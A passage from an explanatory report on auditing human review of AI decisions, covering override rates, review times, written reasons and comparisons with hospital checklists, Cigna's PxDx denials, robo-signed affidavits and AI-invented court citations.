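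If an auditor is wrong about how often careless reviewers open files, checking more of the log won't correct the error, and the margin of error won't reflect it. Suppose the auditor assumes that careless reviewers open 40 percent of files and observes an overall rate of 48.25 percent. The auditor would then report that 15 percent of reviews are careful. If careless reviewers actually open 45 percent of files, the true share is only 6.5 percent. If they open 35 percent, it is 22 percent.

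Validation is also difficult because reviewers will probably take more care if they know their screens are being recorded. The study may then contain few careless reviews, and those few may be unusual. Rates measured on simple claims may not apply to complicated ones, and results from only a handful of reviewers may reflect those people's habits.

The rates can also change after the study, particularly if managers start to count opened files, because reviewers can open a file without reading it. If the seventeen careless reviewers learned to do this in 90 percent of cases, the overall rate of opened files would rise to 90.75 percent. An auditor still using the old 40 percent rate for careless reviewers would calculate that 92 percent of reviews were careful, when the true share was still 15 percent. An attribute that takes some effort to fake, such as a correct answer to a question about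 the file, should stay more reliable, though an auditor would need to test that as well.

### How financial auditors met the same problem

Financial auditors have long had to judge how strong a signature is as evidence, though they don't usually express this as a likelihood ratio. The voucher example comes from paragraph 97 of Auditing Standard No. 2, in *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. If a signature is about as common after a cursory review as after a careful one, its likelihood ratio is near 1. When a signature was unpersuasive, the standard called for reperformance and did not suggest collecting more signatures.

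The same paragraph suggested asking supervisors whether they knew of errors that the signer had missed. This is a good question because a missed error is much more likely after a careless review than after a careful one. But supervisors know only about errors that came to light. At the insurer, a claimant wrongly refused might complain, but one wrongly paid probably wouldn't.

Paragraph 81 deals with an employee who checks other people's work and has never found an error. The auditor had to consider whether earlier controls were so good that no errors reached the employee, or whether the employee lacked the skill to find them. A clean history fits both explanations, so the auditor needs to know whether there were any errors to find. A careful reviewer at the insurer would catch about 36 of the 40 errors they receive in a quarter, so a reviewer who caught none would almost certainly be careless.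 If the AI had made no errors in that reviewer's cases, catching none would not show whether the reviewer was careful.

Asking reviewers how many errors they have found would not show which of them are careful, because all twenty of the insurer's reviewers could truthfully answer that they had overridden 60 recommendations. About 36 of each careful reviewer's overrides were correct, while the others averaged fewer than two correct overrides each. The auditor would have to look at the cases to discover this difference.

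Under the standard, auditors needed to check the answers they were given. In an example from the SEC notice, a sales manager is responsible for investigating invoices with unusually high or low profit margins. Asking the manager whether they do so is inadequate, and the auditor should also inspect the reports and evaluate whether the company acted appropriately on the discrepancies. An auditor also could not rely on a good result from an earlier year, because the same employee might have become complacent or distracted. For AI review, this is a reason to repeat a validation study from time to time, even if the team and the software haven't changed.

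The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) superseded Auditing Standard No. 2 for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, so the voucher passage is no longer in force. Under the replacement, as the CAQ alert points out, auditors must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works just because their other tests found no misstatements in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a quarter without known AI errors does not prove that human review was good, because the AI may have made few mistakes or nobody may have noticed them.

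### Ranking the tests

The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, ranks four types of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce about whether a control works. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of relevant documentation, and reperformance. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The auditor must also establish that the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do it properly.

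For AI review, inquiry would mean asking reviewers what they look for, and observation would mean watching them work. Inspection covers file-access records and notes of what the reviewer investigated, as well as sign-offs. In reperformance, someone else reviews the same case and compares the results.

The standard ranks inspection above observation, but the ranking describes what the tests "ordinarily" produce. A bare sign-off is among the least informative documents an auditor can inspect, so a sample of log entries is not necessarily better evidence than an afternoon spent beside a reviewer. The CAQ says that testing a manager's review typically involves evaluating the steps taken to identify and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions the reviewer reached. Clicking "approve" without opening the file is much easier than writing a note that the reviewer compared a repair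 bill with the policy and found an excluded item. Observation also has limits, because an auditor sees only what happens while they are there, and reviewers may behave differently when watched.

*AS 2201* separates the nature of a test from its extent, which is how much testing the auditor does. In the calculations above, the nature of the test determines the likelihood ratio, and the extent is the number of times the auditor multiplies by it. The PCAOB says that the more extensively an auditor tests a control, the greater the evidence from that test. This is reasonable when the test can distinguish good performance from bad, but a mandatory sign-off has a likelihood ratio of 1, so checking more sign-offs adds no evidence.

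The standard also says that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. This holds for the case-file attribute, where one unopened file is stronger evidence than two opened ones. An auditor who finds many unopened files can therefore report a problem with some confidence on much less evidence than they would need to vouch for a team that opens nearly every file.

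Some audit teams still test a management review without evaluating the specific procedures the reviewer performed. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists this among the deficiencies its inspectors frequently observe. The PCAOB's June 2026 inspection report on PwC (PCAOB, 2026) describes four such failures across two audits. In one of them, PwC chose to test a control in which an energy company's staff reviewed forecasts of future oil and gas production, but did not evaluate what the reviewers had done to judge whether the assumptions behind the forecasts were reasonable.

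It is unclear how common this failure is. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports that KPMG did not sufficiently test the design or operation of controls it had selected in four of the 64 audits inspected, compared with eight of 64 in 2024 and six of 58 in 2023. Those counts cover all kinds of controls, including those that involve no review. The PCAOB also selects most audits for inspection because it considers them risky, and it cautions that results from different years are not necessarily comparable. The counts can't give a failure rate for audits in general, but they show that experienced auditors, working under rules that rank the tests, sometimes accept too little evidence that a control works.

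## What timing, override rates and written reasons show

Many logs contain better evidence than a sign-off. They may show how long each review took, how often reviewers override the AI, and what reviewers write when they do. A computer can analyse these for every entry, which eliminates sampling error, but the results are hard to interpret.

### What an override rate is made of

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how diligent the reviewer is. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping the AI's decisions, nor does a high one prove independence.

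Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. (The letters c and f had other meanings in the Rogan-Gladen correction.) Reviewers override a share c of the wrong outputs, which is pc of all outputs. They also override a share f of the correct ones, which is (1 − p)f of all outputs. Adding the two gives:

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

The insurer's AI is wrong 2 percent of the time. For the three careful reviewers, the formula gives:

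0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.012 = 0.018 + 0.012 = 3.0%

For the other seventeen it gives:

0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.030 = 0.001 + 0.029 = 3.0%

These matching rates come from invented figures, but the problem is general. If 2 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 3 percent of all outputs, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent. Across that whole range, the false override rate only has to fall from 3.1 to 1.0 percent to keep the override rate at 3 percent, because the AI produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

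An auditor who knows p can sometimes learn more from the override rate. Reviewers catch an error only by overriding it, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by p. If the insurer's reviewers overrode only 0.5 percent of recommendations, they would be catching at most a quarter of the errors. If they overrode 10 percent, they would be wrongly overriding at least 8 percent of all recommendations, even if they caught every error. An auditor who doesn't know p can draw neither conclusion, because an override rate of 0.5 percent could mean that reviewers caught every error of an AI that is wrong once in 200 cases, or at most 5 percent of the errors of one that is wrong once in ten.

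Changes in the override rate can reveal more than its level. If p rises by one percentage point while c and f stay the same, the override rate rises by c − f points. If a faulty software update doubled the error rate of the insurer's AI to 4 percent for a quarter, each careful reviewer's overrides would rise from 60 to about 96, while the others would still average about 60. Chance typically moves a count of 60 by about eight, so the auditor could identify the careful reviewers with some confidence. This works only if the auditor learns about the faulty update from another source and the new errors are about as easy to spot as the old ones.

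### Override rates in public systems

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the victim questions, and the software turns the answers into a score from no risk to extreme risk. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, says officers keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure and attributes it to a 2014 study.

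An override rate of 5 percent doesn't establish Eticas's conclusion that the decision is being left to an algorithm, though the conclusion may be true. Officers who changed 5 percent of scores could have corrected every error if 5 percent of the scores were wrong, but at most a quarter of the errors if 20 percent were wrong. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because the government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

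AlgorithmWatch says that officers can raise the score if they see a higher risk. If they can't also lower it, their catch rate for scores that are too high is zero, however careful they are. Officers may also prevent an error without overriding anything, for example by correcting a wrongly entered answer before the software calculates the score. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, so a rate from 2014 is weak evidence of how officers use the system now.

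Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff can disagree with the estimate, and they make the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. An audit covered by Euronews (2024) found that the system directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people as of 2022.

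Government sources give a rough accuracy figure for RisCanvi, a "level of success" of 75 to 80 percent, according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. If that means 20 to 25 percent of its ratings are wrong, and if staff change 5 percent of all ratings, which is a guess based on VioGén, then staff correct at most a quarter of the wrong ratings.

But a reviewer could not have caught every prediction that turns out wrong. An inmate with every sign of being low-risk may still reoffend, and a careful psychologist with the whole file might have given the same rating. When p is used to judge reviewers, it should include only the outputs that someone could have recognised as wrong from the evidence available at the time. That share is smaller than the share of failed predictions, perhaps much smaller, and a smaller p loosens the limit on the catch rate.

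High agreement may also occur either because staff independently reach the same view as the software or because they see its view and adopt it. Martínez Cristóbal, in a socio-legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, raises automation bias as a reason professionals disregard their own judgement. An organisation could distinguish between the two explanations by having staff record a provisional rating before they see the score. The log would then show how often staff initially disagreed with the software and how often they changed their rating to match.

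Poland's system for sorting job seekers adds a third explanation. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice, multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they act on. An adviser who notices 80 percent of errors but dares to override only a tenth of those has a catch rate of 8 percent, the same as an adviser who notices 8 percent and overrides them all. The first needs a different manager and the second probably needs training or more time, but an auditor can't distinguish them by their override rates.

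### The shortest possible review

Review time is easier to interpret than the override rate, but only when it is short. If a review took less than the minimum time needed to read the file, it didn't include reading it, regardless of the reviewer's skill or the AI's accuracy. In a longer review, the reviewer may have read the file or may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call.

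To set the minimum review time, the auditor divides the number of words the reviewer had to read by the fastest plausible reading speed. Both figures should favour the reviewer. Suppose a typical claim file at the insurer has 3,000 words, but the reviewer can settle most claims from the claimant's description and the repair invoice, which total 400 words. Adults usually read 200 to 300 words a minute, so 600 is a generous ceiling. The minimum is then 400 / 600 of a minute, or 40 seconds, while reading the whole file at that speed would take five minutes.

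Suppose also that 70 percent of the insurer's careless reviews take less than 40 seconds, as do the 5 percent of careful reviews in which the on-screen summary settles the claim:

| | Careful reviews | Careless reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 seconds | 300 | 23,800 | 24,100 |
| 40 seconds or more | 5,700 | 10,200 | 15,900 |
| Total | 6,000 | 34,000 | 40,000 |

The auditor, who sees only the last column, can report that in at least 60 percent of reviews nobody read even the essential part of the file. This is far more useful than finding that all 40,000 sign-offs are complete, and it requires only a defensible minimum, not a validation study. It doesn't prove that all 24,100 of those reviews were careless, since 300 were fine, or that the other 15,900 were sound, since most of them were careless too.

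The auditor should count the short reviews instead of averaging all the times. If a reviewer approves 99 claims in five seconds each and leaves the hundredth open during an hour-long lunch, the average is 41 seconds, which is above the minimum. A low average is strong evidence that most reviews were short, because even a few long ones would raise it. If the average is 1.2 seconds, at most 4 percent of reviews can have lasted 30 seconds or more.

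Measuring review time also requires the right timestamps, and many logs record only when the reviewer decided. The time since the same reviewer's previous decision is then a reasonable estimate, unless the reviewer reads thirty cases first and submits them all together. In that case the auditor should divide the time for the whole batch by thirty. A cruder check is to divide a reviewer's working hours by their number of cases. The insurer's reviewers each have 2,000 cases in a quarter of about 60 working days, which gives them around 14 minutes per case, so lack of time doesn't explain the careless reviews.

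### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known timing figures come from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. The software checks the procedure on a doctor's bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, to sign the denial.

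According to company documents that ProPublica cites, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took only ten seconds to sign off a batch of 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

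Cigna disputes the average, but a second figure doesn't depend on timing reviews. An internal scorecard credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. If she had worked twelve hours a day on all 59 days and done nothing else, she would have had 21 seconds for each claim. In 40 ordinary eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds. Either way, she could not have read all the patient files.

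The company's defence is mainly about what there was to review. In its public reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it runs after the patient has had the treatment. Cigna also says the system automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, claims that don't match go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

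This makes the right minimum time much shorter. A doctor who knows the policy by heart can compare two codes in a few seconds, so the scorecard doesn't rule out the review that Cigna describes. But such a review mostly repeats what the software has already done. It could catch a matching error, but would be much less likely to catch a case where the patient needed the test even though the codes don't match, because that usually takes medical information that isn't in the codes. The timing shows an auditor that the doctor did not read the patient files, but not whether the plan or the law required the doctor to read them.

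That second matter is now in court, after patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered health plans that promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors signed the denials. The judge rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also addressed a California law that allows only qualified professionals to issue such denials, writing that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

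At that stage a judge has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the 1.2-second figure is correct or that Cigna broke the law. The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits. He found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's records contained none of the letters that a PxDx denial generates and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Records like these are good evidence of which process handled a claim.

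The case is still some way from trial, which the court's earlier schedule set for 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

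### Written reasons

The value of a written reason as evidence depends on how easily someone could have written it without looking at the case. It seems like the best evidence in a log because it should take some thought to produce.

Copied text is the easiest problem to find, because a computer can count how often a reviewer uses the same sentence. "Reviewed and agree with recommendation" on 900 claims is no better evidence of review than a sign-off. Some repetition is reasonable, however. If a policy excludes flood damage, a careful reviewer will refuse many flood claims for the same reason and may use the same words. A more useful check is whether the reason contains a fact that appears in the file but not in the AI's output or the on-screen summary, such as "The invoice is dated two days before the accident." An auditor can open the file to verify it.

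ProPublica's report includes two denial letters that illustrate the difference, and the second shows that a specific reason can be good evidence of examination and still reflect bad judgement. Cigna refused to pay for a Maryland patient's vitamin D test and told him it was "not medically necessary", a phrase that would fit any PxDx denial. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. This reason suggests that somebody had consulted the records, but it is a poor one, since the patient needed a test to document a deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

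Software can produce specific text too. A Cigna medical officer told the court that every PxDx denial leads to a letter listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. These details may be useful to the patient, but the claims system could fill them all in without a doctor.

Language models make this problem much worse because they can draft a plausible reason from the whole file in seconds. Suppose that at the insurer, 80 percent of careful reviews and 5 percent of careless ones give a reason with a correct fact from the file. Such a reason has a likelihood ratio of 16, which makes it strong evidence of a careful review. If the insurer then adds an assistant that reads the file and drafts the reason for the reviewer to accept, the shares might become 98 and 95 percent, and the ratio would fall to 1.03. The reasons would be longer, more accurate and better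 written, but they would be almost no evidence that the reviewer had read anything. If the same model made the recommendation, its draft may also repeat the mistake that the reviewer was supposed to catch.

An organisation that uses drafted reasons should at least log the draft, the final text and the time between them. A reviewer who accepts a 100-word draft in two seconds hasn't read it. A substantial correction is a good sign, but an unchanged draft is ambiguous because it may have been right.

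Many systems require a written reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. At the insurer, this rule would produce 1,200 reasons but none for the 38,800 approvals, which include all 664 missed errors. It also makes approving quicker than overriding, which encourages unsure reviewers to approve. Requiring a reason for every approval would probably produce more copied text, so asking for one on a random sample of approvals seems better.

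### When reviewers know the measure

All of these measures work best on a log from before anyone used them to judge reviewers, because measurement can change what people do and doesn't always make them more careful. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica, so a doctor who opened patient files would have looked slow.

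Reviewers can easily meet a minimum time without reading the claim. If the insurer announced that it would investigate every review under 40 seconds, the seventeen careless reviewers could open a claim, answer an email and then approve the claim. The 24,100 short reviews would nearly disappear from the next quarter's log, and the catch rate might not change. Disabling the "approve" button for 40 seconds would have much the same effect, except that the three careful reviewers would also have to wait on claims they could decide from the summary alone.

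This kind of gaming can leave traces. A cluster of reviews lasting 40 to 45 seconds that appears only after the announcement suggests that reviewers are letting time pass before they submit. Reviewers may also open several claims at once so that the review times overlap. If one person's review times add up to eleven hours in an eight-hour shift, at least three of those hours overlapped. Neither check will catch a reviewer who waits for varying lengths of time on one claim at a time, because those records will look just like a careful reviewer's.

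Targets for overrides are more dangerous because meeting them changes real decisions. Suppose the insurer decides that 3 percent is too low and tells reviewers to aim for 5 percent. Each of the seventeen careless reviewers now needs 100 overrides a quarter instead of 60. If they choose the extra 40 at random, together they add 680 overrides, of which about 13 correct an error and 667 overturn a correct recommendation. Counting each mistaken override as a wrong decision, as before, the insurer makes about 650 more wrong decisions, even though its new override rate looks more like the result of independent judgement.

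## When complete records were compared with actual conduct

In some workplaces, researchers and courts have found out what people did before they signed, by filming them, reading the underlying files or questioning them under oath. Most of the careful comparisons come from hospitals, where staff have recorded mandatory checks for many years. The clearest evidence involving AI comes from court filings.

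### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic (sign-in), before the first cut (time-out) and before the patient leaves the operating room (sign-out). *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), by Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, studied a Copenhagen hospital where a nurse ticks off the 28 items in the patient's electronic record. The researchers compared those ticks with video of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021.

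According to the records, staff completed 89 percent of the items. The video showed them completing 47 percent, and the gap varied greatly from one item to another:

| Item | Operations where video showed it | Operations where the record showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity confirmed at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Procedure confirmed at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Surgical site confirmed at time-out | 34 | 45 |
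| Team members introduced themselves | 3 | 43 |
| Pulse oximeter checked | 1 | 36 |
| Patient's identity confirmed at sign-in | 45 | 39 |

The records correctly showed a sign-in and a time-out for every operation, but they also showed 42 sign-outs when the video showed only 36. An auditor testing whether a time-out took place would have correctly reported no deviations, while one testing whether the team introduced themselves would have reported 96 percent compliance when the true figure was 7 percent. Staff checked the patient's identity at sign-in more often than the records showed.

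Part of the overall gap comes from strict scoring. Møller and colleagues scored an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but did so silently. They counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. The rule matters because colleagues can correct a mistake only if they hear it. But the 47 percent figure measures how closely the team followed the procedure, and the share of checks done in some form was higher. Anyone observing human reviewers of AI would also have to decide how strictly to score, for example whether a reviewer who knows a policy by heart has to open it.

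Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, also found poor adherence to individual items, in their case at a children's hospital, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* describes a hospital that narrowed such a gap. Its rates of checklist use were acceptable, but adherence to all the checkpoints was poor. Trained observers watched staff over three years, and the hospital adapted the checklist to its needs and clarified what it expected of staff. Adherence rose from 30 to 96 percent of operations, according to ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation.

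Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, and the answers suggest why staff record checks they haven't done. One surgeon said, "If some part of the checklist were done then it's considered complete." Another said nurses leaned towards marking it complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Staff can usually avoid trouble by ticking a box falsely instead of leaving it blank. The researchers invited 913 people and interviewed 51, so the interviews are better evidence of why this happens than of how often.

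False ticks also make it harder to learn whether a check works. Møller and colleagues discuss a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario that reported using the checklist in 98 percent of cases but saw no fall in deaths or complications. The checklist may not have helped, or staff may not have used it as the hospitals reported. Critics pointed to the self-reported data, the short evaluation period and the lack of formal training.

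### Ticks compared with patient files

A Dutch study is more useful to an auditor because it counted errors in both directions. *The antibiotic checklist* (2018), by van Daalen, Hulscher and colleagues, checked 7,881 answers against patients' files. The answers came from doctors in nine hospitals, who had filled in a seven-item checklist for antibiotic treatment. The doctors knew about the study but didn't know that anyone would verify their answers, so they had little reason to fill in the form more honestly than usual.

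The answers matched the files for 76 percent of items. For 21 percent, a doctor had ticked "yes" but the file showed that the step hadn't happened. For the other 3 percent, the doctor had ticked "no" but the file showed that the step had happened.

From these counts we can calculate the likelihood ratio of a real tick. Doctors ticked "yes" for 93 percent of the steps they had taken and 38 percent of those they hadn't, which gives a ratio of 2.4. By coincidence, that is the same as for an opened case file at the invented insurer. But the ratio depends heavily on the item:

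| Checklist item | "Yes" when done | "Yes" when not done | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted the dose to kidney function | 73% | 21% | 3.5 |
| Took two sets of blood cultures | 93% | 36% | 2.6 |
| Followed the local prescribing guideline | 89% | 82% | 1.1 |
| Documented the reason for the antibiotic | 99.5% | 97% | 1.02 |

Doctors' answers about whether they had documented the reason matched the files 91 percent of the time, the best agreement of any item. Yet a "yes" provided almost no evidence that a doctor had done it, because nearly all of them had, and those few who failed to do so also ticked "yes." Records can closely match conduct because most people did the job, even if the records wouldn't reveal the ones who didn't.

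The files are also records, so a step that a doctor took but never wrote down counts as missed. Of the 128 false ticks for blood cultures, 110 were near misses in which staff had taken one set instead of two. About 39 percent of all false ticks were for steps the patient didn't need. Doctors used the checklist for fewer than a quarter of eligible patients, and doctors who skipped it may have behaved differently.

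An earlier trial of the same checklist found no association between using it and a shorter hospital stay, but Van Daalen and colleagues found that patients went home sooner when more steps were both ticked and done. They adjusted for age, diagnosis and other illnesses, but patients who are easier to treat may still account for part of the difference.

### Second checks on medicines

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. This is perhaps the closest hospital equivalent to human review of AI, since one party proposes an action and another has to approve it. Policy at a children's hospital in Sydney required the second nurse to work independently, without hearing the first nurse's answers. In 2016, observers there watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double-check.

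Two nurses completed a check for 93.5 percent of those doses. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent of the doses, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The observers compared the nurses' conduct with the policy, not with their signatures, but nurses can sign in the same two places whether or not they shared the answer. A reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation before opening the case is in much the same position as the second nurse in those checks.

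Required double-checks made no detectable difference to errors. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. This comparison is fairly weak because only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and nurses may have skipped it for a reason. When double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those they didn't.

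The second nurse averaged 6.4 minutes per check. If the insurer's reviewers took that long over each claim, they would easily pass the 40-second test. So a review can take time and effort and still not be the independent check the organisation says it is.

It is less clear how much independence would have helped. In a later simulation at two children's hospitals, 82 nurses prepared medicines with deliberate errors in the orders or supplies. Independent double-checks caught 78 percent of the errors, compared with 66 percent for a single nurse. All of the benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience.

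Other hospitals have different rates. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites observational studies in which nurses did the required double-check for anywhere from about half of doses to almost all. It also warns that researchers often measure adherence by whether someone documented a second check, not whether the check was independent. Some double-checking research therefore has the same weakness as an audit of sign-offs.

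### Affidavits signed in bulk

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claims to know the facts from the loan records. In 2010, it emerged that Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, had testified to signing around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without verifying their contents. At that rate, a full-time employee would have about a minute for each. Employees of other large lenders gave similar testimony, and the practice became known as robo-signing.

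A sample of these affidavits would have looked fine, since each had a signature, a date and usually a notary's stamp. The practice came to light because homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers under oath. Auditors could also question the signer, though not under oath, when a signature on a voucher didn't persuade them.

The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage companies. In April 2011 they reported serious failures in how the companies prepared documents, but found that the borrowers in the sampled files were far behind on their payments. A few of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. Someone who checks nothing can still sign mostly true statements if the underlying records are mostly right. At the insurer, a reviewer who approved every recommendation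 unread would be right 98 percent of the time.

### Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes that case and the many that followed.

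An invented citation is unusually strong evidence that the signer didn't check it, because anyone who looked for the case would not have found it. The court can establish this from the document alone, without a video or a validation study.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

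If so, the decline is not evidence that people are checking more carefully. Let p be the share of AI-assisted filings whose draft contains an invented citation, and c the share of those drafts that the signer catches. The share of filings that reach the court with an invented citation is then p(1 − c). If p is 10 percent and c is 80 percent, that share is 2 percent. Suppose better models then cut p to 5 percent, but lawyers trust them more and catch only 70 percent of the bad drafts. The share still falls, to 1.5 percent, even though the checking has got worse.

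The database can't supply p or c. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out drafts that a lawyer corrected in time, fakes that no court noticed, and AI-assisted filings that had nothing wrong with them. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Hicks points out that most of them involve people representing themselves, so the total is even weaker evidence of how often professional review fails.

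Invented cases are also the easiest errors to prove. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Software that only checks whether cited cases exist would miss such descriptions, so someone has to read the decisions.

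### The effect of being observed

People often work more carefully when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*, a study of 60 health facilities in India, cites research by Leonard and Masatu in which clinicians improved when an observer arrived and later returned to their usual practice. The cameras in Copenhagen had been running for nearly a year before the study, and the observers in Sydney spent weeks on the wards before collecting data, which probably reduced the effect without removing it. Covert tests, like those at airport security, avoid the effect.

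This bias makes observed lapses more convincing than observed compliance. Staff who skip steps while they know an observer is there probably skip at least as many when alone, but if they do everything correctly, the observer may be the reason.

Who does the observing also matters. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, Swiss hospital staff audited their peers' use of the surgical checklist and recorded 98 percent compliance. The researchers thought this was probably too high, since self-assessments tend to show higher compliance than independent audits. In the Indian study, the coaches who reported on birth attendants may have exaggerated the attendants' progress for fear of bad reviews. A team leader at the insurer would have a similar reason to be generous.

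An auditor can use the ordinary log to estimate how much observation changes behaviour. Suppose the insurer's auditor spends a day watching all twenty reviewers, and the auditor's presence turns half of the careless reviews into careful ones. The auditor would see careful work in 57.5 percent of reviews, compared with the usual 15 percent. In the log, the share of reviews taking less than 40 seconds would also fall, from about 60 percent on a normal day to about 33 percent. After a drop that large, the auditor should not treat the visit as typical.

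### Applying the results elsewhere

The foreclosure affidavits and the court filings became known because something had gone wrong, while companies whose employees read every affidavit didn't make the news. These cases aren't a random sample, so the share of organisations where people sign without checking could be large or small.

The hospital studies chose their cases more systematically, but their rates don't transfer easily either. Even within one hospital, adherence can differ widely between two parts of the same checklist. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) observed teams in Basel and found adherence of 96 to 100 percent at the time-out and 22 percent at the sign-out.

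The Dutch figures show that correcting one item with another item's error rates can produce a large error. When doctors answered the item on following the prescribing guideline, they ticked "yes" on 85 percent of forms. Suppose an auditor applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to this figure using the only error rates available, those for the blood-culture item, which the same doctors had filled in on the same form. The auditor would estimate that doctors had followed the guideline in 87 percent of cases, but the patient files showed that they had followed it in 45 percent.

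## Experiments on people reviewing AI output

In an experiment, unlike in most workplaces, researchers know which AI outputs are wrong because they choose them. They mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones people correct. This gives the catch rate, which an ordinary log lacks. In recent experiments, people have corrected anywhere from about one error in seven to more than four in five.

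### How researchers measure automation bias

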